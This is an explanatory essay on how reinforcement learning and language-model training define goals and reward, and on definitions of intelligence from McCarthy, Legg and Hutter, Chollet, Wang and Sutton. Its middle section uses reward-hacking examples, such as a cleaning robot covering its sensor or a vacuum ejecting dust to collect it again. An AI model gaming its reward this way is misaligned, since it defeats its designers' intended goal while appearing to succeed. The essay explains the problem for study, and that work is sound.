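# Goals, Reward and Intelligence in AI: Can a System Have a Goal Without Wanting Anything?

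## What reward, training and goals are

In AI, a goal is roughly the outcome that a system is supposed to bring about, or tends to bring about, such as a won chess game, a clean floor or a correct answer. Many researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by scoring what they do, the goal is often just a high total of a number called reward. In ordinary speech, though, a person who has a goal also wants something. People disagree about whether this is true of machines too, and much of the disagreement comes from using "goal" to mean several different things. Distinguishing these meanings takes some knowledge of how engineers train AI systems.

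### A game with five squares

Reinforcement learning is built on a loop between an agent and an environment. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the agent as whatever learns and decides, and the environment as everything else. At each step, the agent receives an observation and outputs an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a number, the reward. "Agent" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that it has a mind.

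Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A counter starts on one of the three middle squares in a column of five. The only actions are to move it up or down. Reaching either end square finishes the game. Entering the bottom square earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action. "Always move down" is a policy for this game, and so is "toss a coin". The return is the sum of rewards from some point onwards, usually with later rewards counted for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

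G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A value function gives the expected return from each square under a given policy. Without discounting (γ = 1), "always move down" has a value of 1 from all three middle squares. Coin-tossing has a value of 3/4 from the lowest of them, 1/2 from the centre and 1/4 from the highest, because those are its chances of ending at the bottom rather than the top.

The discount factor, γ, changes what counts as good play. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is worth 1 on the square next to the prize, 0.9 on the centre square and 0.81 on the one above. Moving up from the centre is then worth 0.729, against 0.9 for moving down. With γ = 1, a counter that wanders up and comes back earns the same 1 as a counter that goes straight down. Sutton and Barto describe a similar case in an exercise, where a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 the rest of the time, and then finds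 that it gets no better at escaping. The robot has no incentive to be quick, because a slow escape scores as well as a fast one.

The learner has to work these values out from experience. One common method, temporal-difference learning, begins with a table of guesses. After each move it nudges the guess for the square just left, s, towards the reward received plus the discounted guess for the new square, s′:

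V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here η sets the size of the nudge. Suppose every guess starts at 0, with η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first time the counter drops into the bottom square, the guess for the square above it rises to 0.5. The next time the counter moves from the centre to that square, the guess for the centre rises to 0.225, although that move earned nothing. The increases spread back from the prize one square at a time, and a policy that always moves to the neighbour with the better prospects ends up heading down. Large systems replace the table with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on reward changes those weights.

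By convention, the reward comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's motors and sensors. They place the computation of the reward there too, even if it happens on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task. They therefore formalise the agent's goal as maximising cumulative reward, and Sutton's reward hypothesis extends this idea to all goals.

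In Murphy's notation, the policy takes the agent's internal state as input and outputs an action. The reward appears in a separate formula, which updates the policy's parameters. A policy for the five-square game needs the counter's position but not the score.

### How developers make a language model

A language model such as the one behind a chatbot is trained in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the network takes in a stretch of text, mostly from the web, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Murphy classes this as behaviour cloning, or learning by imitation. Nobody scores the model's own output at this stage. The resulting model is good at continuing almost any kind of text, but this doesn't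 make it a useful assistant.

The second stage, post-training, often begins with more imitation, this time of good responses that people have written to prompts. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same loop as in the game. The prompt and the text so far make up the state, the next token is the action, and the network is the policy. The reward is usually 0 for every token except the last, whose reward is the score for the whole response.

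That score can come from human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number, such that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer the raters would pick:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to pick either one. If A scores 1 point higher, they should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. The reward model can then score new answers without a human. The language model therefore trains on a prediction of what raters would choose, and those choices are only a proxy for what the developers wanted. Some developers have another language model judge the answers using written principles, as Anthropic does in its "constitutional AI" method.

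For mathematics and programming, the reward can be simpler. A program gives 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way and released it in January 2025. The model generated a long stretch of reasoning before each answer, but the reward depended only on the answer. The training method compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers the model gave to the same problem. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, and the update makes those two more likely and the other six less likely.

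Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. R1-Zero seemed to start checking its own reasoning spontaneously during training, but Murphy describes a general consensus that the pre-training data already contained such patterns and that reinforcement learning amplified them. Developers also usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts too far from its pre-trained version, because otherwise it overfits to the reward. A language model is therefore trained first to predict the next token, then to imitate good answers, and then to score well without drifting too far.

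### When training stops

Inference time is the period when people use the finished model. The weights are fixed, and the model takes in text and produces tokens, normally without receiving a reward. If a user types "well done", those words become part of the model's input and may affect its next response. They aren't a reward in the technical sense, because no learning rule is running that could use them.

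A model's behaviour can still change within a conversation. It often does better after a few worked examples in the prompt, or after comments on its earlier attempts, and as Murphy points out, this involves no update to the parameters. "Best-of-N" sampling is a borderline case. The system generates N responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one, so the score affects the output even though the parameters don't change. Developers may also save conversations and train on them later, but that is another round of training.

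The five-square game shows why the distinction matters. Once the learner has settled on moving down, we can freeze its table and take away the prize. The counter still goes down every time. No reward is left, yet anyone watching would say that the counter was heading for the bottom.

### Five things called "the goal"

Someone who mentions "the goal" of an AI system may mean any of the following:

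1. The intended goal: what its designers had in mind.
2. The training signal: the number that training pushes up, or the target that it pushes towards.
3. The behavioural goal: the outcome that the system's behaviour tends towards, from a range of starting points and around obstacles.
4. The represented goal: an outcome that some state inside the system stands for, and that helps to select its actions.
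5. The wanted goal: something the system desires, as a person might desire a holiday.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate how training can go wrong. Suppose its designers want a clean office but reward the robot whenever its sensor reports no dirt. They reward the sensor reading because the robot can only confirm the state of the office through imperfect perception, so the training signal and the intended goal differ from the start. Amodei and colleagues add that, in principle, some reward based only on actions and observations would always be equivalent to the true objective, but that it is often far too complicated to use.

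A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can collect full reward by closing its eyes or covering the mess with something opaque. Rewarding it for each mess it cleans up doesn't help much, since it can then make messes in order to clean them. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives a realistic example from an older textbook, in which a vacuum cleaner ejects its dust so that it can collect it again.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) illustrates the gap between the designer's goal and the training reward with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The designer's true reward is 1 for cleaning only the attic and 2 for cleaning only the other two rooms. The simplified reward used in training is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two rooms together, so it ranks the worse job higher. In this setting, the paper calls two rewards "hackable" exactly when there are two sets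 of rooms that they rank in opposite orders.

The intended goal can be indefinite too. In another example from *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer called Alice rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold, preferably along dirt paths. Alice never considers lava, and the robot drives straight into some. In some sense she surely intended the robot to avoid lava, but she had no thought about lava that she could have written down.

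The training signal doesn't determine the behavioural goal either. Two robots trained on the same sensor can learn different goals. One might vacuum until the floor is clean, while the other drapes a cloth over the sensor and leaves the floor dirty. Both would receive the maximum reward.

Suppose two robots both leave the office clean. One keeps a map with the dirty patches marked on it and searches for a sequence of moves that leads to a map with no marks. The other runs its suction all day and turns in a random direction whenever it bumps into something. The floors look alike by evening, so the robots share a behavioural goal, but only the first contains anything that represents a clean floor. If somebody added a patch to the map behind a closed door, the first robot could plan a route that included opening the door, while the second would keep moving as before.

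An engineer could point to where the target is stored in the memory of the robot with the map and show that it drives the wheels. Whether this means the robot wants a clean office depends on what desire is, which philosophers disagree about. Some accounts would count this as wanting, while others would require much more, perhaps including feeling.

That leaves two questions. The first is whether the training signal is enough to define a system's goal. If "its goal is to maximise reward" is a complete definition, researchers can speak of goals, and of intelligence as the ability to achieve them, without taking a view on what happens inside a system or whether it wants anything. If the definition is incomplete, it needs something from further down the list. Specialists still consider the question open. UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* lists the interpretation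 of "reward" among the field's underexamined foundations.

The five senses also differ in whether they still apply once training is over. If the robot with the map runs in the office with its reward disconnected and its weights frozen, its designers still have the same intentions, its behaviour still tends towards a clean floor, and the map is still in memory, but there is no longer a training signal. Anyone who holds that the robot's goal was simply that signal has to say either that the robot now has no goal or that a goal can outlast the reward that defined it.

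## Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition researchers still argue about. People, many animals and some machines have intelligence, in varying kinds and degrees.

Both halves of this definition are imprecise. McCarthy answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. The article doesn't define "goal" either. It comes closest in its account of logical AI, in which a program stores its goals as sentences in a logical language and infers which actions would achieve them. Such a goal is a state inside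 the program, but the definition doesn't require goals to be internal states. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, treats having a goal as depending on how an observer finds it useful to view a system.

### From psychology to a reward signal

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence exact enough to apply to any machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they started from ten existing definitions of human intelligence, most by psychologists. One was the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and another was the ability "to solve new problems". They noticed that the definitions all describe an individual dealing with an external environment. Most also mention success or profit, which implies some objective, and the emphasis on learning implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter combined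 these ideas and defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out wanting and awareness, which some earlier definitions included. Robert Sternberg's, one of the ten, was about achieving "whatever it is you want to attain", and David Wechsler's was partly about acting "purposefully". Another psychologist, Drever, required the animal or person to be aware, "however dimly", of how its behaviour bears on an objective, though Legg and Hutter considered his definition very similar to their own. Omitting wanting and awareness lets their definition cover machines without requiring a theory of mind, but it also means that the goal has to come from somewhere other than the system's own wants.

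Legg and Hutter communicate goals to an agent through a separate channel that carries only a score for the agent's present situation. This score is the reward of reinforcement learning, and the agent's goal is to get as much of it as possible. Building a goal into each agent would limit it to that goal, and a definition for all machines can't assume that they understand language. Explaining a goal doesn't work very well even with a dog or a cat.

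They admit that "in a sense [the agent's] goal is fixed," but don't find this very limiting, because an environment can reward anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. They compare this to animal training. In a narrow sense the animal's goal is always to get more treats, but in a broader sense it is to do whatever trick the trainer rewards. The later "reward is enough" hypothesis, that maximising reward could produce every ability we associate with intelligence, also relies on this flexibility in what can be rewarded.

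Legg and Hutter also consider an agent that has no goal, or that has "no desire to exercise its intelligence" in a way that affects its environment. They allow that such an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they set the case aside because its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence".

### The formula

Their measure of an agent's intelligence, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is:

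Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards, each between 0 and 1, never add up to more than 1.
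- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they in effect reward people for assuming the simpler rule. Giving more weight to simple environments likewise rewards agents for assuming simpler rules.

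The cap on total reward replaces the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, an agent plans only about 20 steps ahead, and for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. With a cap, the timing of rewards in each environment determines how much early success matters.

No program can compute K for every environment, so Υ defines intelligence but can't be used as a practical test. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no computer could implement, has the highest possible score. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low because chess is a fairly complex environment, which gives it little weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue because it gets some reward in most environments.

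### An agent that avoids reward

A toy version with three environments shows how the scoring works. In each one, the agent faces two levers for a fixed number of rounds. Exactly one lever gives a reward in each round, and the available rewards add up to 1. Suppose the environments have complexities of 2, 4 and 7 bits, although real ones would need much longer programs.

One agent, the seeker, learns to predict which lever will give a reward and pulls it. The avoider makes the same predictions but pulls the other lever.

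| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Seeker's reward | Avoider's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same lever always pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The paying lever alternates | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The paying lever follows a longer pattern | 7 bits | 1/128 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Υ(seeker) = 0.9/4 + 0.8/16 + 0.6/128 ≈ 0.280

Υ(avoider) = 0.1/4 + 0.2/16 + 0.4/128 ≈ 0.041

An agent that tosses a coin would collect half of the available reward and score about 0.160, roughly four times as much as the avoider, even though it has learned nothing and the avoider has learned everything the seeker has. The avoider must have learned which lever loses, because it would not pick that lever 90% of the time by luck. Legg and Hutter seem to have anticipated this problem, since they call a random agent the least intelligent "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly".

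The avoider's low score shows low intelligence only if we assume that its goal is high reward. If its goal is low reward, it does just as well as the seeker. The verbal definition is about ability, and in the ordinary sense the avoider can collect reward, since it would only have to reverse its last step. The formula, though, measures the reward that an agent actually collects. In this framework an agent is just a rule that maps histories to actions, so there is no further fact about what it could do if it tried.

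Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, address the problem by letting rewards range from −1 to 1, with negative values as punishments. They define a "dual" for every agent, which acts as the original would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. Suppose the wrong lever in the toy environments now gives a punishment equal in size to the right lever's reward. The seeker's expected totals are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which give it a score of about 0.239. The avoider is its dual and scores about −0.239, and the coin-tosser scores 0.

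Alexander and Hutter prove that this pattern holds in general: Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π). Every environment also has a dual, in which the sign of every reward is reversed. The total reward an agent's dual receives in an environment is minus what the agent itself receives in the dual environment. If an environment and its dual are equally complex, they carry equal weight, and one agent's overall score is minus the other's. The proof therefore needs a reference computer on which every environment is as complex as its dual. They build one by requiring every program to begin with the keyword POS or NEG, which determines whether its rewards are taken as written or reversed. Changing the keyword then produces the dual environment without making the program any longer.

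The avoider may be extremely stupid, or it may be clever and have an unusual goal. Alexander and Hutter suggest that one could ignore the minus sign by taking the absolute value of Υ. If mathematical functions could have desires, they write, we might give the agent "the benefit of the doubt" and assume that it desires punishment. They compare it to someone who gets every question wrong in a true-or-false IQ test, which is as hard as getting every question right. They don't choose between Υ, which measures performance, and its absolute value, which measures how consistently an agent can push its reward to either extreme.

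The absolute value only helps agents whose goal is the exact opposite of the test's. An agent might have a goal that has nothing to do with reward, such as painting every wall blue. It behaves the same when all the rewards change sign, so it is its own dual, and its score must equal minus itself, which makes it 0. A superb chess program whose moves depend only on the board also scores 0, because for every environment that rewards it for winning, another of equal weight penalizes it for winning. The frozen counter in the five-square game, which keeps going down after the prize has gone, would also get 0.

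*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defends this result, arguing that it is reasonable to expect an intelligence measure to give 0 to agents that ignore rewards. It also proves that if a weighted measure of this type gives 0 to every agent that is its own dual, it must give every agent and its dual opposite scores. The proof uses a mixture that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to act as an agent or as its dual. This mixture is its own dual, so it scores 0. Its score is also the average of the agent's score and the dual's, so those two scores must be opposite.

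A score of zero makes sense for an agent that blindly repeats one action, but it is strange for the wall-painter, which might find ladders, mix paint and get through locked doors. If we call the wall-painter intelligent, we are judging it by its own goal, which the formula does not include.

### Wealth and look-up tables

Money also helps people to achieve goals. If intelligence were the ability to achieve them, winning the lottery would make someone more intelligent. McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" rules this out. Legg and Hutter's formula instead controls for wealth by testing every agent in the same environments with the same actions available, so if an environment starts with a full bank account, every agent gets one. Comparisons of systems in actual use lack this control. If one trading program manages a billion dollars and another manages a thousand, their profits don't show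 which makes better choices.

Computing power is harder to exclude because it is computational, even though money can buy it. McCarthy complained that chess programs substituted large amounts of computation for understanding, and thought this showed how little their designers understood about the mechanisms involved. Υ has no penalty for computation, so two agents that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs a million times as much computing power.

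The philosopher Ned Block took this to its extreme by imagining a machine that passes a conversation test using only an enormous table of questions and answers. A big enough table could also come arbitrarily close to the score of any agent on Υ, including AIXI. A finite table must eventually run out of entries, but a finite number of environments and rounds accounts for nearly all of any agent's score, because the weights shrink so fast and each environment's total reward is capped. Nobody could build such a table, since it would need an entry for every possible history, and with two levers and two possible results per round, there are more than 10⁶⁰ histories of 100 rounds. But the objection is about what the definition implies, so the table's size doesn't answer it.

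Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and write that they "simply do not care" whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They give the same reply to John Searle's argument that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. If understanding affects performance in some environment, their intelligence measure, Υ, already reflects it, and if it doesn't, they see no practical reason to care.

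This is a fair reply for engineers who want a machine that works. It is less convincing as an account of the ordinary concept of intelligence, because many people would say the intelligence lay in whatever worked out the table's entries. The table also shows how little of a goal the measure requires. The table doesn't have to represent outcomes, and it doesn't compare possible futures. It only has to contain actions that happen to bring in a lot of reward.

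### Learning efficiency and limited resources

The table gets its score by having all the answers in advance. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) excludes this by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. A system with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can be highly skilled but hardly able to generalise. Suppose two programs begin with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million. They are equally skilled, but the one that learned faster is more intelligent by this definition.

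*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) welcomes this shift from the results of training to the process, and points out that people more readily describe fast learners as gifted than they do "walking encyclopedias". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. Measuring it is also difficult. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

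Legg and Hutter's partial reply is that Υ already favours fast learners, because an agent that takes longer to work out which lever gives rewards collects less before the rounds run out. However, they reject any correction for computing resources, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is persuasive about brain size and processing power, but it doesn't address built-in knowledge, which is all the table has. On that point, Chollet's definition is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence.

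This definition still requires a goal. A system can only acquire skill at a task if something counts as doing the task well, and whoever sets the task decides what that is. If the task is to earn money from the levers, the avoider fails as badly as before. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that the definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it faces. The system must have finite processing capacity, and new tasks can arrive at any time, with any content and under time pressure. The look-up table isn't intelligent by this definition because it has sufficient knowledge and never adapts. Neither is AIXI, which assumes infinite computation. Wang argues that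 people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility and picking the best, which is basically what AIXI does.

Legg and Hutter had considered an earlier version of Wang's definition and judged its requirement of limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if every real system has limits anyway, the definition doesn't need to mention them, and if some new kind of computer escaped them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Wang calls their definition different from his but doesn't call it wrong, and the two sides are partly defining different things. Legg and Hutter want to rank systems by what they can do, while Wang wants to pick out a way of solving problems that ordinary computer programs lack.

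Wang counts a system as adapting if it adjusts sensibly to its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Legg and Hutter partly agree. In their example, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the stranger shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, and they rely on averaging over many environments so that sensible guesses do better in the long run.

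In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) accepts Wang's proposal as "a" definition of AI but not "the" definition. Stone finds it inexact because its key terms only become clear after pages of explanation, and because adapting to an environment doesn't by itself imply anything about tasks or actions. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, to match how people talk about animals and human experts.

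Wang's definition handles the avoider better than the others do. The avoider learns as much from its experience as the seeker, under the same limits, so it counts as equally intelligent. But if adaptation is an attempt, the system must be attempting something. Wang's reasoning system, NARS, keeps goals in its memory alongside its beliefs, so the goal is again part of the system.

### Whose goal the measure needs

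Computing the universal intelligence measure Υ requires a set of environments, a rule for assigning reward and a record of what the agent does. The goal is part of the test, and the agent doesn't have to represent it, let alone want it. Using the formula therefore doesn't require assuming that machines have preferences or desires.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they put the goal in the environment partly for convenience. They point out that the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents, and that in humans the signal is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with complete control over its own reward could just give itself the maximum. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They include the goal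 system in the environment because this is enough for their purposes. The score is calculated the same way wherever the goal system is placed, but its meaning depends on whose goal system it is. Υ measures how well an agent achieves its own goals only if the goal system is the agent's, and if it is the examiner's, Υ measures how well the agent serves the examiner.

A high score is good evidence of ability, because an agent is very unlikely to collect a lot of reward in many different environments by accident. A low score is ambiguous. Legg and Hutter mention a related difficulty with animals, whose ability to solve a task is hard to separate from their ability to work out what the task is. A rat that fails to reach the cheese at the end of a maze may be lost, or it may not be hungry. To infer low intelligence from a low score, we must therefore also assume that the agent's behaviour is directed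 at the reward.

That premise doesn't have to be about desire. If an engineer swapped the rewards between the two levers, the avoider would learn to switch levers and keep losing. This would show that its behaviour depended on the reward and was directed away from it. The wall-painter would carry on as before. To find out how capable it was, the engineer would first have to work out what it was trying to bring about, then move the ladder and see whether it could still do it.

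## The view that an agent's goal is its reward

One way to avoid this investigation is to define an agent's goal as getting a high total reward. The engineer wrote the code that gives out the reward, so on this view we already know what the agent is trying to do. The wall-painter would then have the same goal as the seeker but be bad at achieving it.

The view rests on Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Sutton claims that we can usefully think of all "goals and purposes" as attempts to maximise the expected value of the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", called the reward. This expected value is the expected return used to measure a policy in the five-square game. A scalar is a single number, so there is one reward signal rather than separate ones for food, safety and company.

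Sutton thinks that people who seem to have many goals are really choosing between strategies for getting one thing, which is reward, though he says it took him many years to become comfortable with this idea. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University, he lists money, a big car, a house and personal relationships as examples of such goals. People make trade-offs between them all the time. For example, someone who buys the fancy car may not be able to afford the nice place to live. Later theorems set out when a single number can express a goal, and few other accounts of purpose are precise enough to have theorems about them.

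### Squirrels, kitchens and pebbles

Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021), written with three colleagues at DeepMind. They propose that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as means by which an agent maximises reward in its environment. They distinguish this thesis, which is about what pursuing a reward can produce, from the reward hypothesis, which is about what a reward can express.

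A squirrel's reward might be satiation, or negative hunger. To keep its hunger low, a squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It may also have to mislead other animals about those places so they don't steal the nuts. A kitchen robot's reward might measure cleanliness, as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. The robot would have to recognise dirty utensils in clutter and glare, follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and encourage young children to make less mess. Neither would need a separate goal for vision, memory or language.

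Silver and colleagues suspect that the choice of reward hardly matters if the world is complicated enough. Suppose an agent gets a reward of +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do very well, it might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually start a company to collect them.

Their best evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its reward in Go was 0 until the final step, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned openings, endgames and when to play safe, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself as often as its designers like. Silver and colleagues conjecture that the result extends from board games to kitchens, but they give no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need.

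TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". The criticism has some merit. Silver and colleagues accept that a reward can be chosen to encode any behaviour, so saying that a squirrel maximises some reward is compatible with anything it might do. Only the further claim, that one simple reward chosen in advance would lead to a wide range of abilities, could turn out false.

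### "Almost by definition"

Sutton gives Hanson a shorter argument for the same conclusion. He starts from McCarthy's definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals. An intelligent system therefore needs a goal, and Sutton calls reward "a modern way to formulate the goal". He concludes that a system with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent, "almost by definition". Hanson asks whether this would apply to a cat that learns all sorts of strange behaviours to get food. Sutton replies that the ability comes in degrees, and that cats are "really intelligent".

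Hanson also complains that the paper leaves out internal models, which an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. Sutton favors models but says they didn't belong in the paper: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." An agent needs a model to get reward, and the theory is that specifying the reward is enough to drive a learner to build one. Sutton compares this to the levels of explanation proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. Reward belongs to the level that describes what a system computes and why, while the other levels describe the algorithm and the physical parts that do the computing.

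Similarly, the chess puzzle "White to play and mate in three" states the problem completely without indicating how to solve it or why anyone would want to. One solver may love chess, and another may be passing time on a train.

Sutton's co-authors and readers often describe the link between goals and rewards more loosely than "the goal is the reward". Silver and colleagues describe a reward as a measurement of "progress towards a goal". McGill University lecture slides on the paper, also called *Reward is Enough*, describe rewards as "a flexible representation of goals" and suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title. If reward represents a goal or measures progress towards it, the goal is presumably something else. Claiming that the goal is the reward therefore requires an operational definition.

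### Where desire drops out

An operational definition defines a term by the operations used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in 1927, when he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that Bridgman had faced a measurement problem in his own laboratory, where he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. All the known gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways to measure them.

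The psychologist Edward Tolman treated desire the same way. In his work with rats, he defined hunger by the time since the last feeding. He didn't deny that hunger was also a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment, and the time since feeding was good enough.

Sutton's argument works in the same way if we take "goal" operationally:

1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.
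2. An agent's goal is a high expected total of a specified reward signal.
3. To measure how well an agent achieves its goal, run it many times in an environment and average the totals.
4. An agent that gets high totals in a wide range of environments, because of how it computes, has a general ability to achieve goals.
5. That agent is therefore intelligent.
6. Nobody needs to know whether the agent wants, prefers or feels anything to carry out these measurements.

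Step 2 removes any reference to desire. In step 1, the word "goals" still has its everyday meaning, which suggests that somebody wants something. Step 2 replaces this with a number that an engineer can look up, and the rest is running the agent and doing arithmetic. Two laboratories could agree that one agent averaged 0.9 and another 0.4 even if they disagreed completely about whether machines have minds. Asking agents about their goals wouldn't obviously be better, even if they could answer. Sutton and Hanson agree that people's explanations of their own behaviour are mostly "made up stories about what's going on".

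The usual objection to operational definitions is that if a measurement defines a concept, nobody can ask whether the measurement is a good one. Engineers often ask this about rewards. When they see the vacuum cleaner eject its own dust, they conclude that the reward was a bad measure of the goal. Under step 2, that conclusion makes no sense unless "the goal" means the designer's goal. Silver and colleagues seem to see the difficulty, because they add in a footnote that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal it serves.

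Bridgman later conceded that his formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote in *Cumulative Record* that it "cannot be taken literally". Step 2, like Tolman's clock, is easier to defend as a convention for a particular job. It lets researchers define machine intelligence without assuming that machines have desires, but it can't show that they have none, just as the clock couldn't show that rats don't feel hungry.

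The convention also suits machines better than squirrels. An engineer can read a robot's reward in its code, but a squirrel's has to be inferred. Silver and colleagues suggest that it is satiation, then mention survival time, avoiding pain and reproductive success as alternatives. Hanson tells Sutton about experiments from the 1970s in which animals had learned to press a lever for food. When researchers put a bowl of free food at the back of the box, the animals kept pressing the lever. They ate from the bowl only when the lever was locked, and soon went back to check the lever. If food was their reward, they were working for it when they could have had it without working.

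Sutton responds that "we don't know what our rewards are", and that they probably include things like coming to understand the world. He may well be right, but then observers have to infer the reward from the same behaviour it was supposed to explain, so there is no independent total to measure in step 3.

### Is this behaviourism?

Behaviourists held that psychology should explain what animals and people do through stimuli, responses and reinforcement, without appealing to inner states. Hanson, who was "raised on BF Skinner", tells Sutton that the paper feels very similar. He also brings up language, the classic difficulty for Skinner. A mother corrects "we go to the store" to "we went to the store", and the child answers "yes, we go to". It is hard to identify the reward supposed to shape the child's grammar.

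Sutton rejects the comparison, though he admits that he hasn't studied the old controversy carefully. As he understands it, behaviourists weren't allowed to talk about what was inside, and "AI is all about what's inside". Hanson asks what changed inside AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, to make it so strong. Sutton answers that it learned a value function, which he calls its intuitive sense of whether it is winning, and a policy, its intuitive sense of which move to make. Silver and colleagues also distinguish reinforcement learning from behaviourism, saying that it allows an agent to build and use internal state.

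This is a good defence of the research but a weaker defence of the definition of a goal, because value functions and policies are parts of the solution, and Sutton has just said that reward specifies the problem. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. They call this focus on environments a "behaviourist view" and want to balance it rather than reject it entirely.

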